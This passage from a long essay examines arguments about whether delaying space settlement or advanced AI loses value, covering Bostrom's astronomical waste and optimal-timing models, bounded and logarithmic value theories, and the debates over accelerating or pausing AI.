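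Torres argues that nobody could build such a state across star systems. Colonists would evolve into different species with different emotions and ways of thinking. The distances between colonies would make shared institutions almost impossible, and their weapons might be too destructive for threats of retaliation to keep the peace. Torres would therefore apply maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and thinks this rules out settlement.

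Danaher objects that this argument relies on a series of events that are merely possible. He also thinks isolation would make war less likely, since colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over.

Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He calculated that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. It would also take at least ten million years, giving the other side plenty of time to prepare. Plunder would make little sense when there were billions of undefended stars to take instead. He added that new kinds of people are likely to appear on Earth too, where they could attack one another far more easily.

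These replies make a war between galaxies look very unlikely, but they are less reassuring about war within the solar system. Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020), which influenced Torres's paper before the book was published, concentrates on dangers closer to Earth. Long-range missiles travel through space to reach targets on Earth, and according to the book's abstract, this has made nuclear war more likely. Deudney also thinks space colonies would create severe new threats.

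In his review *Dark Skies* (2020), the engineer Kenneth Roy explains that Deudney classes colonisation with technologies whose risks exceed their rewards. Another review of the same title, on the Bayesian Investor Blog (2023), complains that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that his own policies would turn out better. The criticism is fair, but Deudney's warning matters even if the danger is small. Suppose settling the solar system soon carries a 1% risk of extinction, and waiting a year to agree on rules lowers it to 0.999%. That reduction is more than 60,000 times the break-even figure.

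### When settlement might do more harm than good

A settled galaxy could also be worse than an empty one for reasons other than war. Tomasik (2015), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects settlement to increase total suffering even if humans stay in control, for example by spreading wild animals to other planets. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* compares preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery whose outcomes are possible futures, some of them terrible.

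Suppose an empty galaxy is worth 0 and a settled one has a probability p of being worth 1. If settlement goes badly, the galaxy is worth −b. The expected value of settling it is then

p − b(1 − p).

| Chance that settlement goes well | Bad outcome as bad as the good one is good (b = 1) | Three times as bad (b = 3) | Ten times as bad (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.4 |
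| 50% | 0 | −1 | −4.5 |

If the value is negative, delay is a gain and humanity's survival does harm, unless the benefits to people alive today outweigh that harm. Nobody has good evidence for p or b, and people disagree about how much suffering it takes to outweigh a given amount of happiness, so it is uncertain whether the value is positive or negative. Ćirković objects that Torres imagines simulations full of suffering but leaves out happy ones. He adds that wild animals will go on suffering whether or not people leave the Earth.

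Even if space settlement has negative expected value, a year's delay would prevent only about one part in 5 billion of the expected harm on Ord's figures, while never settling would prevent all of it. Torres therefore overstates the importance of delay, as do people who use Bostrom's numbers to argue for haste.

Improving the odds would achieve far more. If b is 1, raising the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 60.1% increases the expected value from 0.2 to 0.202, a 1% gain that would be worth a delay of about 50 million years. Tomasik likewise recommends working to make settlement go well instead of opposing it, since many people care deeply about humanity's spread into space.

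### No duty to make the future as good as possible

Even if delay causes a real loss, people may have no duty to prevent it. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) collects arguments from supporters and critics of giving the far future priority. In one chapter, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the principle that when a great deal is at stake, people ought to choose one of the best options, unless doing so would violate a serious moral constraint or require a large personal sacrifice. Combined with Bostrom's estimates, this principle could imply a duty to prevent the loss.

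Charlotte Unruh rejects this principle in another chapter. She thinks people should help others often enough but may choose whom to help and how, so they need not always do the most good, even when that would take little sacrifice. Chappell asks readers to imagine someone who could save a drowning stranger by pressing a button that sends a robot lifeguard, but who refuses because the rescue does nothing for music, the cause that person supports. Chappell thinks this refusal would hardly be decent. Chappell also argues that good people want to know what is best, not just the least they can get away with.

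This argument is persuasive for drowning strangers, who already exist, but it may not extend to people who might never exist. *Staking our future*, a Global Priorities Institute paper, summarises philosopher Andreas Mogensen's case that creating better lives can make the world better without being a duty. Someone who never exists has no wellbeing at all, so even an extraordinary life is not better for anyone than never existing.

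Emma Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* argues from contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individual complaints without adding them together, so saving one life comes before curing any number of headaches. Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease. Treating them all would save 5,000 lives on average, but the same money could instead save Arthur, who is already dying. His complaint is far stronger than anyone else's, so a contractualist would save him.

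Curran argues that 5,000 of the others do not have complaints as strong as Arthur's when the threat is a catastrophe such as an asteroid impact, where either everyone dies or nobody does. Each person's complaint must then be discounted by the tiny difference that the precautions make to the risk. The case for speeding up progress has a similar weakness, because five years of faster progress might do a great deal of good in total but would probably benefit each future person only slightly.

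Her conclusion is hard to accept in more familiar cases. It seems to imply that a government should not protect a city of ten million against a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting if the same money could save one patient. Curran answers that a programme covering many such disasters would almost certainly save somebody eventually, while attempts to influence the far future are too unlikely to succeed. But she admits that this answer would not justify a programme with only a 70% chance of saving lives.

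Curran also assumes that the future population stays the same size. The astronomical waste argument is about people who might never exist, whose complaints are presumably weaker still. People alive now have much stronger complaints. If a year's delay cut a 20% risk of catastrophe to 10%, the chance of survival for everyone alive would rise by ten percentage points, which probably outweighs any future person's complaint about progress arriving a year late.

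Unruh's approach may also favour safety. *Longtermism*, a forum essay, credits her with the point that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to provide a benefit. By that reasoning, releasing a technology that kills everyone would be worse than settling space late, which only fails to provide a benefit.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people who will probably exist in the distant future already have rights, though weaker ones than people alive today. In his view, the present generation would wrong people living two thousand years from now if it ignored climate change for trivial benefits, even if somebody fixed the problem before then. His argument seems to support safety more than speed, because later generations as a whole will probably exist, but the extra people who would exist only if settlement started a year sooner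 may not.

### Using the future to excuse harm today

The size of the future doesn't affect the choice between speed and safety, because it multiplies the value of both, but it does affect how either compares with harm to people today. If the future could hold 10⁵⁸ lives, cutting extinction risk by one part in 10³⁰ would save 10²⁸ lives on average, about a billion billion times the present population. On paper, that could justify almost any harm to people today. So could settling space one second sooner, which is worth about 10²⁹ lives under Bostrom's estimate for digital minds.

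Torres pressed this charge in two later essays, and Becker makes it central to his book. He writes that once people call a threat existential, it becomes "impossible to outweigh" with any lesser threat. He also argues that nuclear war and climate change are political problems that technology alone will not solve. *What We Owe the Future* (2026), a critique of MacAskill's book of that name, warns that talk of future generations can provide "cover for deferring justice" to poor communities already living with pollution. It adds that this does not disprove that we have duties to the future.

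Defenders reply that Torres quoted philosophers unfairly. According to *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Torres left out the words "for standard utilitarians", with which Bostrom introduced his advice to put existential risk first. Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a disaster that humanity survives as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next line, Bostrom suggested regarding the badness of such a disaster and that of an existential catastrophe as equally unimaginable.

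The more important defence is that the numbers do not override every moral rule. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, points out that Greaves and MacAskill apply their principle only where there are no serious moral constraints. Del Río Rodríguez says nearly all utilitarians think people should almost always follow ordinary moral rules, but he concedes that, for a utilitarian, a large enough number can outweigh anything.

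The defenders are right about the quotations, but a company or government that finds the numbers useful can ignore a qualification in a philosophy paper. It is safer to reject some harms whatever the result of the calculation, particularly when the harm is certain and the benefit depends on a probability of one in 10³⁰ that nobody can measure.

### What each objection defeats

| Objection, if correct | Case for speed | Case for safety based on future lives |
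|---|---|---|
| An unlived life has no victim | Fails, unless people alive now would benefit | Fails |
| Untouched places have value | Weaker, or fails if they are worth more than settled ones | The same |
| Settlement would bring dangerous wars | Weaker, and may reverse | Favours delaying settlement |
| Settlement would bring more suffering than happiness | Reverses | Reverses |
| Nobody has to do the most good | No duty to hurry | No general duty, though causing a catastrophe is still wrong |
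| Vast numbers can excuse harm | Limits what people may do to go faster | Limits what people may do to be safer |

Even if all of these objections are correct, there are still ordinary reasons to oppose extinction, because more than eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. Someone convinced that settlement would be terrible might think that future suffering outweighs even this loss. But killing people would violate their rights, and extinction might leave the galaxies to another species that would treat them worse.

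The only objection that could strengthen the case for speed is that an unlived life has no victim. Someone who accepts this objection may also hope that people alive today will live to enjoy the results. In the earlier example, that possibility raised the break-even risk reduction to about 0.65 percentage points.

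## 2014 to 2026: If extra resources add less and less value

Someone can regret the lives that late settlement prevents and still doubt that the last of 20 billion galaxies adds as much value as the first. On the total view, it does if its people are as happy. On other views, each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before, and on some of these, a year's delay loses almost no value.

### Three ways to value a galaxy

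Let n be the number of stars that a civilisation uses.

- Linear value is n. Twice as many stars are worth twice as much, as on the total view.
- Logarithmic value is log₁₀(1 + n), so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* illustrates this with money: going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.
- Bounded value approaches a ceiling. With the formula n/(1 + n), one star already gives half of all possible value, and no number of stars gives more than 1.

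The table compares a future with one galaxy of 100 billion stars to a future with 20 billion such galaxies. The last three columns are for the larger future. Extinction is worth 0 on every view.

| View | One galaxy | 20 billion galaxies | Lost by a year's delay | Lost through a 1% extinction risk | Delay that loses as much as the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²¹ | One part in 5 billion | 1% | 50 million years |
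| Logarithmic | 11 | 21.3 | One part in 245 billion | 1% | 2.5 billion years |
| Bounded | 0.99999999999 | Almost exactly 1 | One part in 10³¹ | 1% | No delay is long enough |

With an 80% chance of survival, the break-even risk reduction is the usual 0.000000016 percentage points on the linear view and about 0.0000000003 points on the logarithmic view. On the bounded view, it is about 10⁻²⁹ points. Even if settlers waited until only the Local Group was within reach, they would lose less than one 100-billionth of the value, provided they could still use its matter.

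This depends on the ceiling on value being low. If all 20 billion galaxies together provided only half of that maximum, a year's delay would lose one part in 10 billion, half as much as on the linear view.

The loss from delay also depends on whether the ceiling on value applies to the whole of history or to each year. If each year has its own ceiling, a happy society on Earth might already be close to it, so settling space late would still lose very little. But reaching such a society a year late would lose a year of value, or a billionth of the total if a billion years remain.

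### The common-sense utopia

The main reason to believe in a low ceiling is that people's intuitions seem to imply one. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that harms nobody, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered. Intuitively, this future has at least a large fraction of the value of the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi think people should not trade it for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better future is.

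On the total view, they should. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so if the utopia uses one of them, a 0.1% chance of filling them all is worth 10¹⁹ utopias. In a forum debate in March 2025, MacAskill gave a less extreme case, a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. On the total view, this gamble is also worth taking because its expected value is twice that of the original utopia, but he found that hard to believe.

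If value grows with the logarithm of resources, both gambles are bad bets even without a ceiling on value. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why anyone should prefer a ceiling to a logarithm, while conceding that with a logarithm the old problems return once the numbers are large enough. The numbers would have to be very large, since by the formula above a 0.1% chance is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10³⁰¹ stars. But a logarithm still implies that it is worth giving up the utopia for a 2% chance of all the stars within reach, a gamble many people would also refuse.

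These intuitions are some evidence against linear value, but people are bad at imagining large numbers and may be unable to picture what 10²² utopias would add. The total view also doesn't imply that a small utopia is bleak. The researcher Fin Moorhouse makes this point in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, warning against thinking of a future as barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

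### What a ceiling does to the astronomical numbers

Suppose the ceiling equals the value of a trillion happy lives, each counted in full. Removing a 1% risk of extinction is then worth up to 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. That is a strong reason for caution, but it no longer outweighs everything else. Cutting the risk by one part in 10³⁰ is worth at most a billionth of a billionth of one life under this ceiling, compared with 10²⁸ lives on the linear view with 10⁵⁸ possible lives.

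Survival still matters more than anything else on the list, because a civilisation that dies out now never gets near the ceiling on value. But a civilisation that survives will reach that ceiling even if it expands slowly, so speed no longer matters.

However, the ceiling reduces the value of helping people today. If humanity survives and fills the galaxies, total value will be so close to the maximum that curing someone's illness now adds almost nothing. The cure has its full value only if humanity dies out soon, so if the chance of that is 20%, the cure has at most about a fifth of its usual value. Few people who find the common-sense utopia appealing would welcome this result.

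### The ceiling as a defence of maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi call the simplest theory of this kind bounded total utilitarianism. It adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function f that always rises but never passes a ceiling:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …),

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the wellbeing of each individual. If the ceiling is low, nearly every future in which humanity survives comes close to it, which would justify maxipok's focus on survival.

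MacAskill and Assadi reject this defence. It works only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the world is not already close to it. If the world were already close, the future could add little value, and there would be no special reason to protect it.

Their strongest objection concerns suffering. They imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in constant agony. Making this future ten times larger seems to make it many times worse, perhaps ten times, so there is apparently no limit to how bad things can get. But if there is a limit to how good things can get, the worst futures matter far more than the best. One happy solar system would be about as good as any future could be, while 10²² solar systems full of agony would be about 10²² times as bad as that is good. Even a chance of slightly more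 than one in 10²² of such a future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and people who followed maxipok would then be protecting something they should want to prevent.

One could avoid this by limiting badness too. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, explores a theory with both limits. It starts from the idea that a world of endless identical copies of the best life would be missing something. Under the theory, a new experience adds less value as the number of similar experiences grows. In a toy version with nine kinds of experience, a world with only one kind can never be worth more than 6, however many copies it contains, while a varied world can approach 9.

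On this theory, delay does serious harm only if the lost galaxies would have contained kinds of experience that the remaining ones could not. That seems unlikely, because a year's delay loses only a few of the 20 billion galaxies. But MacAskill suspects that getting near the maximum value might take trillions of trillions of kinds of life or experience, and that value might rise almost in proportion to numbers for much of the way. If so, a common-sense utopia could still be far below the maximum.

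The limit on badness creates what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Once enough similar suffering exists, adding more makes the world hardly any worse, so one barely happy life could outweigh any amount of additional suffering of that kind. He considers such cases the theory's greatest difficulty. The problem is serious because a torture victim suffers no less when others have suffered in the same way.

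### If much already exists elsewhere

A ceiling may also matter less than it seems to, because humanity is probably not starting from zero. If the universe already contains a vast amount of value, everything humanity could add might cover only a small piece of the curve, and a small enough piece of any curve is almost straight.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved results of this kind for several theories on which the value of a world is not simply a sum. One is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average wellbeing. They imagine 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. Raising everyone to 2 brings the average to 2, but creating new people at 1.5, however many, can never bring it above 1.5. An average utilitarian therefore prefers to help the existing people.

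If the world also contains a quadrillion animals that exist either way and have a wellbeing of 0, creating 10 billion new people becomes the better way to raise the average. Helping the existing 10 billion people adds 10 billion units of wellbeing to the world's total, while creating 10 billion new people adds 15 billion units and makes the population only 0.001% larger. Creating twice as many would raise the average by almost twice as much, so average utilitarianism starts to resemble total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of every life.

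The general result is that, with a large enough background population of average wellbeing c, adding N lives of wellbeing w changes the average roughly in proportion to

N × (w − c).

New lives count as an improvement only if they are better than the background average. Even modestly happy settlers would therefore make the world better if most existing creatures have poor lives, but they would make it worse if the universe is full of blissful aliens. In the second case, delaying settlement would be a small gain.

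Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is at least much larger than the present human population, since the Earth alone has trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals at any time. They conclude that even average utilitarians should care much more about existential catastrophe than people have assumed. They also reject the reply that people should ignore the background when they make decisions.

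The same thing happens under a low ceiling if aliens count towards it. If aliens beyond humanity's reach already use as many stars as humanity ever could, a year's delay loses one part in 10 billion of what humanity could add, by the bounded formula. If they use a hundred times as many, the loss is almost exactly one part in 5 billion, as in the linear case, and the break-even risk reduction returns to about 0.000000016 percentage points. The vast future also regains its advantage over present-day causes, because the ceiling now reduces the value of both by about the same proportion.

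Bounded value is therefore a poor reason to be confident that delay is harmless. A defender could apply the ceiling only to life that comes from Earth, but it is hard to see why other people in the same galaxy should make a happy life count for less if aliens do not. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that ancient societies or distant aliens should affect what is best today, an objection that applies to every theory in which the value of a life depends on how many others there are.

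### Is our universe too small to care about?

In 2014 the programmer Wei Dai gave a different reason why a larger reality might matter. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but current cosmology suggests a limit of something like 10¹²⁰ operations. He asked whether the waste possible in such a small universe was worth caring about.

He imagined a total utilitarian, Tom, and an egoist, Eve, who both thought the small universe and an unimaginably larger one were equally likely. They could agree that Tom would pay Eve $1 million if the universe turned out to be small, and Eve would pay Tom $100,000 if it turned out to be large. Eve would expect to gain $450,000. Tom would also be glad to agree, because money spent on safety would do far more good in the larger universe.

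Wei Dai then applied this to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom and Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates who care about astronomical waste would make Tom's deal, giving up votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. Since the universe seems to be small, they would now have few votes left.

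If this is right, the total view counts for less in decisions about both speed and safety, and the interests of living people count for more. The break-even risk reduction would move towards the figures for people alive today, such as the 0.65 percentage points in the earlier example where some of them hope to enjoy the results.

But nobody had actually made the deal, and Wei Dai noticed that he still cared about astronomical waste. He left open whether he should act as if his delegates had traded their votes. One commenter replied that some deals can't be made even though they would be worth making. Another thought the parliament might be a bad model of moral uncertainty, and Wei Dai agreed that the result had made him more sceptical of it. In a 2018 follow-up, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he accepted that a total utilitarian might not be persuaded. An imaginary deal seems too weak a reason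 to stop caring about a loss one would otherwise consider real.

### What the owners of galaxies would want

Even if value has a low ceiling, the people who control space may not behave as if it does. Economists describe some people's preferences as quasilinear, meaning that one kind of spending satisfies them less and less while another kind never loses its appeal. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

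ln(x) + y/1,000,000,

where x is the number of dollars spent on comfort and y the number spent on a favourite cause. The first million dollars go on comfort, because each of them adds more satisfaction there. Every dollar after that goes to the cause. With a billion dollars, this person gives it 99.9% of the money despite caring about it only slightly.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that selfish wishes can be linear too, so the cause is not always a good one. Someone might want twice as many years of bliss, twice as many copies of themselves or twice as many shrines to their own image. Others might collect galaxies as people now collect stamps, or want more of them than a rival has. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence about how owners of galaxies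 would behave, but it does not suggest that wealth alone makes people generous.

Such owners would have a reason to hurry even if reaching more galaxies added almost no value and there were therefore no moral case for a race.

Sharing is easier if extra resources add less and less value. Suppose a tenth of the 20 billion galaxies go to people who use them well and the rest stay empty. The future then has 10% of its possible value on the linear view, 95% on the logarithmic view and practically all of it on the bounded view. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests making the Milky Way a common-sense utopia and giving the other galaxies to total utilitarians. In the example above, people who believe in the low ceiling would lose about one part in 100 billion of what they want, and the total utilitarians one part in 20 billion. The first group would have no reason to hurry, because the Milky Way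 will stay within reach.

Groups with linear preferences have more trouble agreeing, because each wants every galaxy for its own purpose. They can still gain by trading if there is something they all value a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everyone shares. If a million of them agree to spend everything on the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could buy alone, and ends up a thousand times better off than if they had all bought simulations.

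Sharing can also go badly. To extort resources, one group might threaten to create things another group hates, such as suffering animals. If badness has no limit, carrying out such threats in a single galaxy could outweigh everything good in all the others. This is another reason MacAskill and Assadi doubt that a ceiling would make nearly all surviving futures equally good.

### Being unsure which view is right

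Someone who gives equal credence to linear and bounded value needs a way to compare the two views. If the best future is equally good on both, the break-even risk reduction is 0.000000008 percentage points, half the linear figure, because delay hardly matters on the bounded view. If one happy life in an otherwise empty universe has the same value on both, so much more is at stake on the linear view that it determines the result, and the figure stays at 0.000000016 percentage points.

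MacAskill and Assadi list several such methods and note that philosophers have not agreed on one. The choice between these two methods changes the answer on speed against safety by only a factor of two. The choice matters far more to someone deciding between existential risk and present-day poverty, because the second method restores the astronomical numbers that the ceiling had removed.

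## 2023 to 2026: The argument in disputes over speeding up or pausing AI

Counting only people alive today, instead of all future lives, makes the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay several million times larger. This difference explains much of the recent dispute over whether to speed up AI or pause it.

### Calls for speed

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for haste in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also hoped the population would grow to 50 billion, and then far more as people settled other planets. He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he blamed for turning people against technology.

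Effective accelerationists, an online movement that Andreessen praised, appeal more directly to the cosmos. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos, co-founded the movement. Its *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) proposes following the "will of the universe", which supposedly favours civilisations that capture more and more energy. It declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it would accept a future of machines.

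Neither text estimates how much a year's delay would lose. On the total view, it would lose at most a few billionths of the future's value, so the size of the cosmos gives almost no reason to hurry. Andreessen's point about preventable deaths is much stronger because it concerns people who are already alive.

An accelerationist could reply that AI poses no serious danger, or that slowing down is itself dangerous. Either claim would justify speed if true. But on the total view, someone who relies on the first claim has to be almost certain that a year of precautions would achieve nothing.

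### Calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

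Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) treats disaster as almost certain under present conditions. Even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

These appeals do not depend on the prospect of settling other galaxies, since extinction would kill everyone alive. Bostrom's 2003 argument strengthens them for anyone who also counts future lives.

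### Two very different thresholds

On the total view and Bostrom's 2003 figures, a year's pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one in a billion. An even smaller reduction is enough on Ord's figures.

Suppose instead that only people alive today count, and that advanced AI would end death from disease and ageing as soon as it arrived. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is now 10%, a year's pause has to lower that risk by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many people as it loses.

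The calculation is rough, and it leaves out several things:

- New treatments would take time to develop and reach everyone. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the threshold would be about half as high.
- It assumes that survivors gain so many years that their remaining natural lifespans hardly matter. If AI added only a decade or two, extinction would be much worse than missing the benefits, so the threshold would fall.
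- Life might also become much better, which makes waiting more costly and raises the threshold.
- People could die during the pause in a war or pandemic that advanced AI would have prevented. This raises the threshold too.
- Medicine might improve without superintelligence, and many people care about what happens after their own deaths. Both lower it.

On this calculation, a six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023 would have to reduce risk by about 0.35 percentage points to benefit people alive today. A reduction of a tenth of a point would be too small for that, but it would still justify the pause on the total view, which also counts future people. Someone who thinks six months of safety work could reduce risk by a full point should support the pause on either view.

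### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Bostrom touched on the interests of living people in 2003 and returned to them at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is equally true, with about 170,000 people dying every day.

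His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases expected lifespan if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

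which means a risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply only if the alternative is never to launch. When people can wait and make the technology safer, accepting a 90% risk today would usually be foolish. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research reduces the remaining risk by a constant proportion each year, and calculates how long to wait. The table gives his results when that proportion is a tenth. Each row after the first adds an assumption to the row above.

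| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year adds less value | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

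Discounting favours waiting here because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. The prospect of a better life after the launch favours launching sooner, since every year of waiting postpones it. Very fast safety research also shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow research makes waiting pointless.

The first row understates how long it is best to wait. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. The actual figure is about 0.75%, because most deaths of people alive today are still decades away. His assumption overstates the number of deaths during a short delay, so a year's wait has to reduce a 20% risk by nearly two percentage points to be worthwhile. With realistic death rates, which rise slowly as today's population ages, the best wait at a 20%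 risk is about ten years instead of eight months.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Researchers may learn more about safety once they can study the dangerous system itself. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available from a later pause between its completion and its release. In one of his schedules, researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 5% a year before AGI exists. Once it exists, the rate is 70% a year for about four months, 25% for another year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that.

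On this schedule, the first 1.3 years with the finished system cut the risk almost in half, from 20% to 10.5%. After that, each year of waiting reduces it much less. If AGI were available today, the optimal pause in Bostrom's model would be 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for an initial risk of 80%.

He also considers the case where AGI would normally take another five years. At a 20% initial risk, the best plan in his model is to develop it at once, if that were possible, then pause for 1.3 years before launch. By his formulas, the launch would come about four and a half years sooner than under the best plan without acceleration. The risk at launch would be 10.5% instead of 9.4%.

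The two views differ on this trade. For the sake of people alive today, an extra percentage point of risk may be worth accepting, because more than 3% of them would die in four and a half years. On the total view, the delay itself loses almost nothing. Even if other existential dangers added 0.1% a year, arriving sooner would avoid less than half a point of risk, too little to offset the extra point.

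Bostrom models safety tests that riskier systems are more likely to fail. Developers launch early after good results and keep working after bad ones. Testing lengthens the average wait before launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. The tests help only if developers are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before releasing it widely. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark suggests in issue 445 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI* (2026), that critics might compare this advice to trying to catch a falling knife. The calculation assumes that developers can recognise when to pause. If they pause too early, they gain little, and if they pause too late,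 they may already have lost control.

### The calculation he left out

Bostrom had also planned to analyse the interests of possible future generations. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had left this for later work "which might never get done".

Bostrom cites a model by Damon Binder that weighs the one-time risk of launching AGI against the ongoing risk of waiting. If launching now carries a 20% risk and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, the best wait is about 33 years, compared with 1.3 years in Bostrom's calculation for living people. On Bostrom's own safety schedule, the risk at launch would have fallen to under 5% after 33 years.

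If there were no other dangers and a year's delay lost only a billionth of the future, the best wait would be about 700 years. The best wait therefore depends heavily on whether future people are counted. A 700-year pause would still not be a sensible policy, because nobody can predict the pace of safety research for that long or rule out other dangers.

Smaller concessions to future people can also lengthen the wait before launch. One reader recalculated Bostrom's first model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, that sacrifice extends the wait from eight months to nearly 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

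### Criticisms and replies

Many people alive today care about later generations. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its model ignores people's wishes for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end and for a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, and that this concern favours haste. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had postponed, and that AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better.

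His answer about parents is reasonable, but his answer about the end of the world is less satisfactory. If living people want humanity to continue, an account of their interests should include that desire, which extinction would frustrate.

Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that philosophers can usefully work out what a moral view implies without endorsing it. He said this view was not his considered opinion, though he thought it might form part of a more complicated one. He also said that governments mostly care about their present citizens, an even narrower group than everyone now alive.

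The first commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as support for acceleration and forget its qualifications. Bostrom called this "plausible" and said that staying "on message" had never been his strength.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint more angrily in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). Bostrom says he is considering only existing people, which Häggström calls "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom tell anyone who finds the conclusions reckless that he was only exploring a point of view. Häggström still holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, since misaligned AI might destroy everything before Bostrom writes one that looks beyond existing people.

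Häggström also complains that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone builds superintelligence, though he does not ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison is weak here because people could not refuse a launch that might kill everyone the way a patient can refuse an operation. In reply to a related criticism, Bostrom said that his analysis could inform the decision, whoever ought to make it.

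His averages also don't show how people's interests conflict. Bostrom notes that the old, sick and poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier date. He adds in a footnote that his "risk of doom" can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, killing 97% of people so that the rest could live 1,400 years would then be about as acceptable as a 97% chance of killing everyone. One commenter pointed out that almost everybody would find the first option appalling.

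A more practical criticism is that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. In one example, AGI arrives in five years, the initial risk is 50%, and death rates then fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds. The fall in death rates lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. With a lower discount rate and an 80% initial risk, the best pause exceeds 22 years. Bostrom told critics that progress against ageing had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might help. He took this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

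### Growth and the risk worth taking for it

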